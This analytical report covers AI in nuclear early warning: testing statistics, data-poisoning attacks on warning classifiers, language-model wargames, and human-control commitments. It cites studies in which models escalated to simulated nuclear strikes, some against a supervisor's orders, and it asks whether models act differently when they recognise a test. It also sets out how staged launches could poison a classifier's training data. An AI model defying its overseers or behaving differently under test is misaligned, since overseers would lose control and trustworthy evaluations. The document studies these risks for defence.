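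The Defense Innovation Unit also asks for "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects when data are degraded. In those conditions, a reliable program would often have to report low confidence. If the Unit rewarded bidders for high confidence scores without checking their calibration, it could buy an overconfident system.

The feedback described above can also raise a model's confidence. If the model gives a doubtful track a score of 60% and the archive records the track as a missile, the next round of training pushes the score for similar tracks towards 100%, although there is no new evidence about them.

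### Poisoned data

The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that an adversary can poison training data or tamper with code to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular signal. It also warns that manipulated inputs can distort early-warning analysis after the system enters service. Such attacks are hard to notice because large models are opaque.

An adversary could also poison the data without breaking into the archive. The satellites record its launches, so it could stage events for them to record. Suppose a certain flicker in the exhaust has appeared in three missile launches and one harmless event, so the model associates it with a missile 75% of the time. If the adversary then fires 27 small research rockets with the same flicker, only three of the 31 recorded cases are missiles, and the figure falls to about 10%. The adversary could later give its missiles that flicker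 to make them less conspicuous.

The opposite attack would train the system to associate a harmless pattern with missiles, so that someone could set off false warnings later. It would be harder to carry out by staging events, because the attacker would have to launch missiles or make harmless events look convincingly like launches. It would also be more dangerous for the attacker, unless the aim was to provoke a war between two other countries.

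Poisoning is easier when there are few real examples. If one country conducts ten of the 65 launches that the satellites record in a year, it supplies about 15% of that year's missile data. Engineers can limit the weight of data from any one country, but they would then learn less about the missiles that concern them most.

The Defense Innovation Unit requires its software to record where each piece of data came from. Together with protection against tampering, this would help engineers find and remove records that an intruder had added or changed. It would help less against staged events, because the satellite really did record the research rockets. An analyst would have to suspect a deception and keep those recordings out of the training data. Freezing the model gives the analyst time to do this, whereas a system that learned from new recordings immediately would already have trained on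 them.

### Three hundred thousand trials

Tests can reveal many of these faults, but very low error rates require a great many trials. Suppose engineers want to show with 95% confidence that a model errs less than once in 100,000 cases. If its true error rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of n independent trials without an error would be 0.99999ⁿ. They need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

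0.99999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.99999) ≈ 300,000

This assumes the model makes no mistakes during the test. If it makes one, the engineers need about 474,000 trials to reach the same conclusion.

How long it takes to measure a model's error rate depends on the kind of error. Engineers can measure how often the model mistakes a harmless event for a missile by using the about 78,000 false tracks that appear each year. Measuring how often it misses a missile takes longer because it requires real launches, and there are only about 65 a year.

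| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed | Time to collect enough false tracks | Time to collect enough real launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.4 days | 4.6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 weeks | 46 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 months | 460 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years | 4,600 years |

The table is encouraging about false alarms, the main concern for anyone trying to prevent an accidental nuclear war, because engineers can gather the necessary recordings within a few years. They cannot do the same for missed launches, which will also worry a government that relies on missiles in silos. If engineers respond to that worry by making the model more sensitive, they may increase false alarms.

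Even with an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the model would mistake a harmless track for a missile about four times every five years, given 78,000 tracks a year. People and other sensors would still have to catch those mistakes.

The Northrop Grumman filter's perfect result in a trial of 100,000 tracks is hard to interpret because Sodders does not say what proportion of the tracks came from real launches. If real launches were as rare as they are in normal operation, the trial included only about 83 of them, and a filter that missed one launch in 28 would have had a 5% chance of catching them all. If half the tracks came from real launches, the result would rule out, with 95% confidence, a miss rate above about 1 in 17,000.

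Wars provide more launches, but fewer independent trials than launches. Missiles in the same salvo often share a design, a launch area and the weather, so a model that detects one will probably detect the others. To estimate the equivalent number of independent launches, statisticians commonly divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each salvo and ρ is the correlation between results within a salvo. With ρ = 0.5, 300 launches in ten salvos of 30 provide about as much information as 19 independent launches.

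### Testing a changed model

*ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 Strategic Command instruction that treats NC3 as a testable system and quantifies the reliability of its command procedures. A similar figure for a learned model would apply only to the version engineers had tested.

American warning software will have many versions. In March 2025 a Space Force official told DefenseScoop (2025) that FORGE deliveries might come once or a couple of times a year. SciTec describes continuous improvements to the operational system. Some updates may not involve learned components, but any update that changes such a component, or the data it receives, calls for new tests. With two updates a year, each version would process only about 33 real launches before being replaced. Even if a version missed none of them, a true miss rate of 9% would still be plausible.

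Engineers can test a new version without waiting for new events by comparing its answers with the old version's on archived tracks, which would also help to train operators. If the two versions agree on 300,000 independent tracks, engineers can be 95% confident that they disagree less than once in 100,000 cases under those conditions. Any error by the new version is either one that the old version also makes or a case where the two disagree. If the old version had already passed its own test at 1 in 100,000, engineers can therefore be at least 90% confident that the new version's error rate is below 2 in 100,000.

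Some of the evidence about the old version can thus carry over to the new one, but only if engineers show that the two behave alike. An update that changes no results in 300,000 cases may hardly be worth installing. When the versions disagree, engineers have to find out which was right, and for a rare kind of launch they may have no correct answer to check against.

Repeated use also makes the archive a weaker test. Suppose engineers develop 20 versions, each with an error rate exactly at the limit they want to rule out. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The engineers may then install that version, believing it is safer than the others. A separate team could prevent this by keeping some recordings secret from the developers and using them only for a final test, though it would need new recordings after enough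 final tests. New satellites would also make some old recordings less relevant.

Engineers could keep a frozen version of a continuously learning model on duty while a copy learns, test the copy at intervals, and install it only if it passes. The system would then adapt more slowly, but a new missile usually takes years to develop, so a few weeks' delay would rarely matter. The delay would matter more if an enemy used an unfamiliar decoy or form of jamming during a war. A system that learned immediately might adapt in time, but nobody could have tested the version advising the leaders.

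## Simulated nuclear crises with AI players

Researchers cannot test how AI would advise a government in a real nuclear crisis, so they run simulated crises with AI players. Recent experiments use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict the next piece of text from enormous collections of writing, including Cold War history and books on nuclear strategy. Some of the models used nuclear weapons in most of their games. Whether that is alarming depends on what the rules rewarded, which moves were available and how the researchers worded the prompts.

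*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes an early wargame in which people acted out a future confrontation involving the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas. The players could give their forces more or less autonomy, and they used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the simulated autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. However, the game used no AI, and people decided how the simulated systems would behave. Its results therefore mainly reflect what experts expected of AI and cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

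### The first games between models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each game, copies of one model made the decisions for eight invented nations over 14 turns, while another model described the consequences. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no special event, and the researchers ran each combination of model and opening ten times. The nations could do anything from negotiating a trade agreement to launching a nuclear strike. The researchers measured escalation by adding up the nations' actions, counting violent ones much more heavily than threats.

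According to Fujimoto and Benz's (2026) summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear attacks were rare, though they occurred with most of the models. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Fujimoto and Benz report that some of these launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not remove the risk.

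### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta has a much larger army. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

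Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, eleven diplomatic and conventional measures, and ten nuclear ones. Payne showed the models only verbal descriptions of the actions and gave each action a hidden value to measure escalation. The values included −95 for complete surrender, 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, and 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

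Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or more, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. That count may overstate how often the models fired weapons, because the actions valued at 850 and 950 are threats of a strategic strike. All-out nuclear war, valued at 1,000, occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000. In about 650 choices, no model made any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which the models chose 45 times.

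GPT-5.2 seemed to play much more aggressively when games had a deadline. Nine games were open-ended, with up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, although half of them ended in a win well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly by showing restraint while its opponent advanced. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline.

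These numbers are small. If deadlines made no difference, six wins and six losses would still split at least this unevenly by chance about 6% of the time. The deadline games also had more frightening prompts. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat would mean prison or execution for the leadership. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a dispute over mining rights, with a 15-turn deadline and no threat to the country's survival in the prompt. So the deadline probably mattered, though the experiment can't show how much.

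### What the rules rewarded

Each action in Payne's game had a numerical value. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory, roughly in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. For example, a side that answered a conventional offensive with a tactical nuclear strike gained territory. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the winner lost no points for the cities it destroyed. The models did not see the values of the actions, but they could see the results of earlier turns.

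These rules make the lack of concessions less surprising. A model could offer a deal in its public statements, but it would lose ground if it withdrew first, and the game could have only one winner. Real crises can end in a trade that lets both governments claim to have gained something. In 1962, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba after the United States promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

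The same problem affects Payne's finding that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. After a model reached 450 or more, its opponent de-escalated in the next turn only 18% of the time in his main results, or 14% in an appendix that counts 28 cases. De-escalating would usually have put the opponent further behind, so the low rate is partly a result of the scoring rule.

The rules did not make nuclear war inevitable, however. When GPT-5.2 played itself in an open-ended game, neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one of them slowly lost territory for 40 turns. Under the same rules, Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never did. The tournament is therefore better evidence of differences between models than of how often any of them would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

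Payne's descriptions of the models' personalities need similar care. He calls Gemini "The Madman" and quotes it describing its style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase from the profile of State Beta's leader that Payne had written into the prompt. He replies that every model played both states and that its typical behaviour persisted in either role. That is a reasonable defence of the differences in play, but Gemini's use of a phrase from its prompt is still not evidence of its personality.

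### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026 a larger experiment used single questions instead of a game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country asking for advice and added sentences to some prompts, which produced 9,514 versions. Eight models answered each version five times, with the options reshuffled each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

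In the escalation scenarios, the models advised a nuclear-armed state and had five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. In one scenario, which closely matches Posen's idea of inadvertent escalation, a country's conventional strikes have destroyed half of its opponent's nuclear arsenal, and the opponent must decide how to respond. In the published sample answer, Google's Gemini recommended that the United States make a nuclear threat after such an attack by China.

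The researchers mainly measured how often a model recommended either nuclear option. A model answering at random would have done so 40% of the time.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | All five answers the same | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 0.98% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.75% | 25% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 16% | 0.89% | 37% | 27% |
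| GPT-5.2 | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 1.93% | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0.74% | 36% | 20% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 0.65% | 49% | 17% |

All eight models almost always avoided nuclear use, but nuclear threats were much more common. Across the eight, a model gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two officers asking it the same question could receive conflicting advice.

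Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78% of its recommendations of nuclear use came from prompts to which it had also given a non-nuclear answer. Staff could easily detect that kind of instability by asking the same question several times, but repetition would not reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. It reached 450 or more in nine of its 14 appearances in Payne's tournament, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers in the benchmark. Part of the gap arises because the tournament figure counts games rather than single answers, and because Payne's 450 threshold includes some threats. But in the mining dispute GPT-5.2 chose tactical nuclear strikes. The main difference was probably the situation. In that dispute, GPT-5.2 was losing a contest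 that was about to end, whereas in the benchmark it gave advice once and never saw the result. Neither figure measures the model's general willingness to recommend nuclear weapons.

### How the question changes the answer

The share of nuclear recommendations in the benchmark varied widely with the country being advised. Across all eight models, it averaged 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. For GLM, it ranged from 13% for the United States to 55% for North Korea. Some of this may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore don't call the differences bias. The differences would still matter to a government using a model to predict a rival's behaviour, because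 a tendency to expect nuclear threats from North Korea could make that country's ordinary precautions look more dangerous.

Added pressure had a smaller effect. In two added sentences, the researchers told the models that the country's survival was at risk and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. For the other five models, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Other researchers have found greater sensitivity to wording. Jensen and colleagues cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording the description of a military crisis changed the models' decisions, and Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

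The list of moves offered to the models also affects their answers. Four of the benchmark's five escalation options involve a threat or use of force. In a sample of the prompts, the researchers added "None of the above" and asked models that chose it to propose their own course of action. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation cases and in 28 of 72 cases on other subjects. Only one of the 40 proposals had a nuclear element, and many combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with force held in reserve. At least one of the two reviewers matched 28 of the proposals to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. The original list seems to have distorted some answers without creating the overall pattern.

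None of these experiments tested whether the models behave differently when they recognise a game. "State Alpha" and "Premier Beta" are obviously fictional, and a model trained on many accounts of wargames may continue the story as such accounts usually go. It might play more aggressively because nobody can get hurt, or more cautiously if the prompt resembles a safety test. Researchers could check by presenting the same crisis, with identical facts and options, both as a game and as a routine staff document with realistic names, attachments and irrelevant details. Even then, the models might recognise both as tests.

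Results can also change with the version of the model. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, while the benchmark used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so differences between the two experiments' results could come from the models, the questions, or both. There is some evidence that tendencies persist across versions. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had earlier models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with the other or exploit it. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's models played ruthlessly, OpenAI's cooperated even when it hurt their results, and Anthropic's played flexibly. Payne saw similar tendencies in the nuclear games, but he expected his models to be replaced soon and did not assume that newer versions would behave the same way.

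### Are people more cautious?

There is limited evidence that AI systems in wargames are "more trigger-happy than humans", as the introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, describes them. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios as the models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made the closest comparison, giving national security experts and language models a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the models' responses "can be more aggressive", and add that the game had no nuclear options. It therefore can't show whether experts would have used nuclear weapons less often.

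Payne contrasts his results with the fact that no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But leaders in real crises had families, cities and careers to lose, unlike people responding to hypothetical ones. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a clear majority of Americans approved of a nuclear attack on Iranian civilians if it would save 20,000 American soldiers. Part of the apparent difference between models and people may therefore come from comparing imaginary wars with real ones. Payne also points out that eighty years without nuclear use is a short record, and that the taboo may be more fragile than it looks.

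A fair comparison would give experts the same prompts, options and time limits as the models, and have each expert answer some questions twice. That would show whether people are more restrained than the models and whether they are more consistent, which shouldn't be assumed. Jensen and colleagues propose collecting expert answers as a next step, but warn that this would take many experts because they can disagree sharply.

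### What a chatbot can reveal about nuclear warning

The objection that Payne's tournament is irrelevant to nuclear early warning is convincing for the detection stage. The chatbots in the tournament played heads of state and chose between actions such as a ceasefire and a nuclear strike, whereas a warning classifier scores tracks in satellite data. The tournament therefore provides no evidence about a classifier's false-alarm rate, calibration or ability to recognise a new missile. Payne also writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

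One of his scenarios closely resembles a false warning. It tells each side that the other is preparing a massive surprise attack and may launch within hours. Claude, playing against Gemini, doubted the intelligence because the briefing gave it only moderate confidence, and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, treated its opponent's repeated nuclear warnings as cover for final preparations and chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. The two games had different opponents and histories, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they show that models can interpret a similar warning in opposite ways. People caught NORAD's false alarms at the interpretation stage.

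Language models could influence that stage without controlling a weapon. In the ChinaTalk interview, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, suggests that AI could recommend options to a president. It might identify targets that matter little to the political objective or that another weapon has already destroyed. Such advice could lead to a smaller response. But a badly designed tool could rank a nuclear threat near the top of its options, and a leader with a few minutes to decide may not ask what the software left out. The danger would be greater if the leader's staff had automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily.

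Militaries already use language models for other work. Jensen and colleagues cite the Pentagon's launch of a general AI platform in December 2025 and a Washington Post report from March 2026 that described Claude as central to the American campaign in Iran. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon strategy to connect the command systems of all its forces, with AI organising and analysing incoming information. Integrating NC3 is one of its five priorities. These examples don't show that a language model currently drafts a president's nuclear options, but they are a reason to test the models' advice before anyone gives them that job. The tests would preferably use the system that staff would use, since it would have its own instructions, documents and tools and could behave differently from the general models in the benchmark.

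### An experiment on learning in use

The language models in Payne's tournament and the benchmark were frozen, so the results reflect what the models had learned in training and do not show what a self-learning system would do. Payne's program added a short history to each prompt, listing the opponent's last five announcements and actions, along with any major deception, whose recorded importance faded by about 15% a turn. A model could adapt to this history during a game but started the next game without it.

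Even this limited memory could mislead a player. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and did not carry out its threats. From this pattern, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into an all-out attack. Retraining Gemini after every turn would have given it 18 more examples in favour of its mistaken forecast.

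To study how a model learns during use, researchers could put three copies of it through several long series of crises against a scripted opponent. The first copy would stay frozen and see no history of earlier crises. The second would also stay frozen but receive that history in its prompt, and the researchers would retrain the third after every ten crises. At first the opponent would make many threats but never attack. Later, it would start carrying out its threats in some series and holding large but harmless exercises in others. The researchers could then measure each copy's missed attacks and false alarms.

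After each round of retraining, the researchers would test all three copies several times on each of the same simulated crises, which they would keep out of the training data. If nuclear recommendations became more frequent only in the retrained copy, learning in use would be the likely cause. But retraining can change a model's behaviour regardless of what the data contain, so the researchers would also need a fourth copy, retrained just as often on records with randomly shuffled outcomes.

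The researchers should also vary what the model learns to predict. One version of the experiment could train it to predict the opponent's intentions, which are known because the opponent follows a script. Another could train it to predict the opponent's next alert, including alerts that the model's own advice had provoked. If the model's advice became more alarming only in the second version, the probable cause would be feedback between the two sides, as in the toy model of mutual alerts. The researchers could then replace the scripted opponent with another learning model to see whether the two drove each other to higher levels of alert.

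Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nuclear recommendations from 10% to 15%, using the customary 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of independent test crises they would need for each copy is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

Payne ran 21 games, and the benchmark has 76 escalation scenarios. More distinct crises would be needed, because answers to the same crisis tend to be similar, evenqover hundreds of runs. Testing every copy on the same crises could somewhat reduce the number needed. Researchers could have a language model write the rest cheaply, but crises written by one model would all reflect the same assumptions about how wars begin.

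## Commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear use

No government has publicly proposed letting software decide to use nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea. None is a treaty, and only one is in national law. Some apply only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others could extend to the information used to make it.

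### What the governments promised

The United States, Britain and France made the most ambitious promise in August 2022, in a joint working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They said they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The paper has no legal force, and any of the three could abandon the promise by announcing a new policy. Britain had already promised in June, in its defence AI strategy, to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. In October the Biden administration included the joint promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy. The review replaced "human control and involvement" with "a human 'in the loop'" and covered decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it.

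The word "informing" makes these promises broad, because satellites, radars, analysts and advisers all inform a president. But the promises apply only to "critical" actions, and none of the three governments has published a list of those actions. In 2024, all three governments and Pakistan endorsed the same wording at a summit on military AI in South Korea.

The Trump administration restated the American policy in May 2026 but left out the phrase about critical actions. It promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The new wording could be broader, since it no longer exempts actions that are not critical, or narrower, since a single person somewhere in the process might now be enough. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of the old policy.

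The promise between the United States and China is much narrower. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is political, not legal, and covers only the decision to use the weapons. In a white paper a year later, China said that people must take "ultimate responsibility" and that all "relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. Read literally, that would include a decision to move the weapons or put them on alert.

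The only commitment in national law is Section 1638 of the American defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. Congress first gives its opinion that AI could make early-warning networks more secure, provided that the military takes care not to expose its most critical strategic assets. It then declares that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the checks that confirm an order is genuine and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when officers carry out a president's decision on nuclear use.

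Section 1638 is law, but it bans no system, requires no tests and sets no penalty. It mentions early warning only as an area where AI could help. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, confirms that the policy allows AI in early warning. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the next year's defence act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. It is unclear whether any of them changed Section 1638, but the factsheet still quoted the original wording in July 2026.

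In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint", but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. In its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders.

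The complaint about definitions has some basis. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that it is not fully clear what states mean by "human control", "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop", and attributes slow progress on norms and standards to the lack of a shared understanding. However, states are unlikely to agree on definitions if they keep the terms out of their negotiations.

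### The General Assembly's resolution

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a broader text proposed by Mexico, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The preamble mentions shorter response times, automation bias and misleading outputs, all of which can cause problems long before a launch decision. Despite the word "demands", a General Assembly resolution of this kind is only a recommendation.

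The General Assembly vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that all the nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution or abstained, but they also think it gives states a platform for further talks. The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among the opponents, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The United States also voted no.

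These votes are weak evidence that a government wants to automate nuclear launch. France voted against the resolution even though the preamble quotes its promise of human control. It may have objected to covering every command system instead of only critical actions, to the request for published policies, or to the passages on nuclear disarmament. The American motive is just as uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes an American warning about "a global governance regime", but the delegation was explaining its vote on a different resolution, about military AI in general.

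### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

The treaty's 191 members had a chance to agree on common wording at their review conference in New York in April and May 2026. These conferences work by consensus, so a final document on human control would have had the support of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes. It would still have been a political commitment rather than an amendment to the treaty.

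The first draft, in early May, included human control over nuclear weapons. It also referred to interference with command systems and to the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces, which is close to the danger Posen described. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* records a call for the text to require effective human control over every decision on nuclear use. Several states wanted stronger language on AI in command systems, and the May 13 revision added a reference to the risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

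The second revision had the strongest language, calling for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and urging the nuclear-weapon states to keep their forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert". The third revision, on May 21, dropped both passages, as Elbahtimy (2026) noted that day in *One Day To Go*. It only called on the five states to "explore voluntary measures" to reduce risk, and its list of possible topics included the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies.

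Russia appears to have been the main obstacle to the language on human control. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, write that Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement supported some version of it, while Russia called it unnecessary. According to InDepthNews (2026), Russia alone had opposed the passage on AI in earlier drafts. Sethi and Samudra still conclude that the treaty's five nuclear-armed states as a group want to keep the issue as a bargaining chip. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, provide some support for that conclusion, reporting that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. But the United States and France had both reaffirmed human control in their national reports to the same conference, so the evidence of a joint strategy on AI is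 weak.

The deletion made no difference because the conference president, Do Hung Viet, never put the final draft to a decision. The members could not agree on it, chiefly because of a sentence about Iran. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The next will be in 2031.

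In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce human control of nuclear use. In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, but it is unclear whether the dialogue covers nuclear command.

### Following one warning

Suppose an American satellite detects a faint flash over Russia during a crisis. A learned filter classifies it as a possible missile, and a second program combines it with radar data. A forecasting program's estimate of the risk of attack has been rising for days. Officers disperse bombers as a precaution, and planning software generates options for the president. The president decides, and officers transmit the order. The table gives a plausible reading of how far each text applies.

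| Step | US–China statement, 2024 | American, British and French paper, 2022 | Section 1638 | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detects and classifies the flash | No | If "critical" | Favours AI, with care | If warning sensors count as command systems |
| Software forecasts an attack | No | If "critical" | No | If it is part of a command system |
| Officers disperse bombers | No | Probably not | No | Yes, if the order uses nuclear command systems |
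| Software lists options for the president | No | Yes, if "critical" | No | If it is part of a command system |
| The president decides | Yes | Yes | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |
| Officers transmit and carry out the order | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2022 paper and the UN resolution could therefore cover detection, classification, forecasting and the options put before a leader. Neither specifies what a person has to do at those steps. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop", which the factsheet quotes, requires an operator to select targets and authorize an attack on them. That makes sense for a weapon, but a filter for false missile tracks does not attack anything. To approve each of its decisions, officers would have to go back to reviewing tens of thousands of tracks a year. If officers looked only at the tracks the filter passed on, they would never see a missile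 it had rejected, yet a government could still claim "human involvement".

"Positive human actions" is equally vague. The Army required "positive human control" of Patriot, and in Hawley's experience officials thought that a person at the console was enough. None of these texts sets the conditions that make a human check useful, such as time, independent evidence and permission to refuse. They also do not distinguish between a frozen model and one that learns in use. An officer supervising software that had changed since its last test would count as human control just as much as an officer supervising a thoroughly tested version.

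The most important gap for inadvertent escalation is that the US–China statement covers nuclear use but not the dispersal of bombers. Two governments could keep the promise that Biden and Xi made and still frighten each other into a war by letting software recommend every change in alert and approving each recommendation within seconds.

### The value of a narrow promise

Rivals have been able to agree on the narrow promise to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Biden and Xi did so when their governments agreed on little else about nuclear weapons, whereas the broader UN text won no votes from nuclear-armed states. Writing for the Arms Control Association in 2025, the retired American general Jack Shanahan described a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorizing or executing a launch. Leaders, legislators and officers can also understand a simple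 rule without studying the software.

The rule excludes fully automatic retaliation, which a government might one day want. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to later accounts, its designers considered a fully automatic version but kept duty officers in the chain. A government that feared losing its leaders to a missile with a flight time of eight minutes could be tempted to remove the officers. A public promise would not stop it, but would give officials who opposed the idea something to cite and other governments grounds to object.

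Critics reply that the promise does not address the more likely dangers. Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient". The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 support this judgement, because all three happened while people controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, as governments now promise they will. If Brzezinski had telephoned Carter to report 2,200 missiles and Carter had ordered a launch, the United States would have started a nuclear war without breaking the promise.

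The two arguments are compatible. The promise makes an automatic launch less likely but does almost nothing to prevent a mistaken launch ordered by a leader. It would do harm if governments used it as a reason not to discuss warning systems. Russia's description of the NPT language as "unnecessary" suggests this could happen, though its full reasoning is not public. In an interview with ChinaTalk, former American officials discussed why the agreement with China is "only the starting point".

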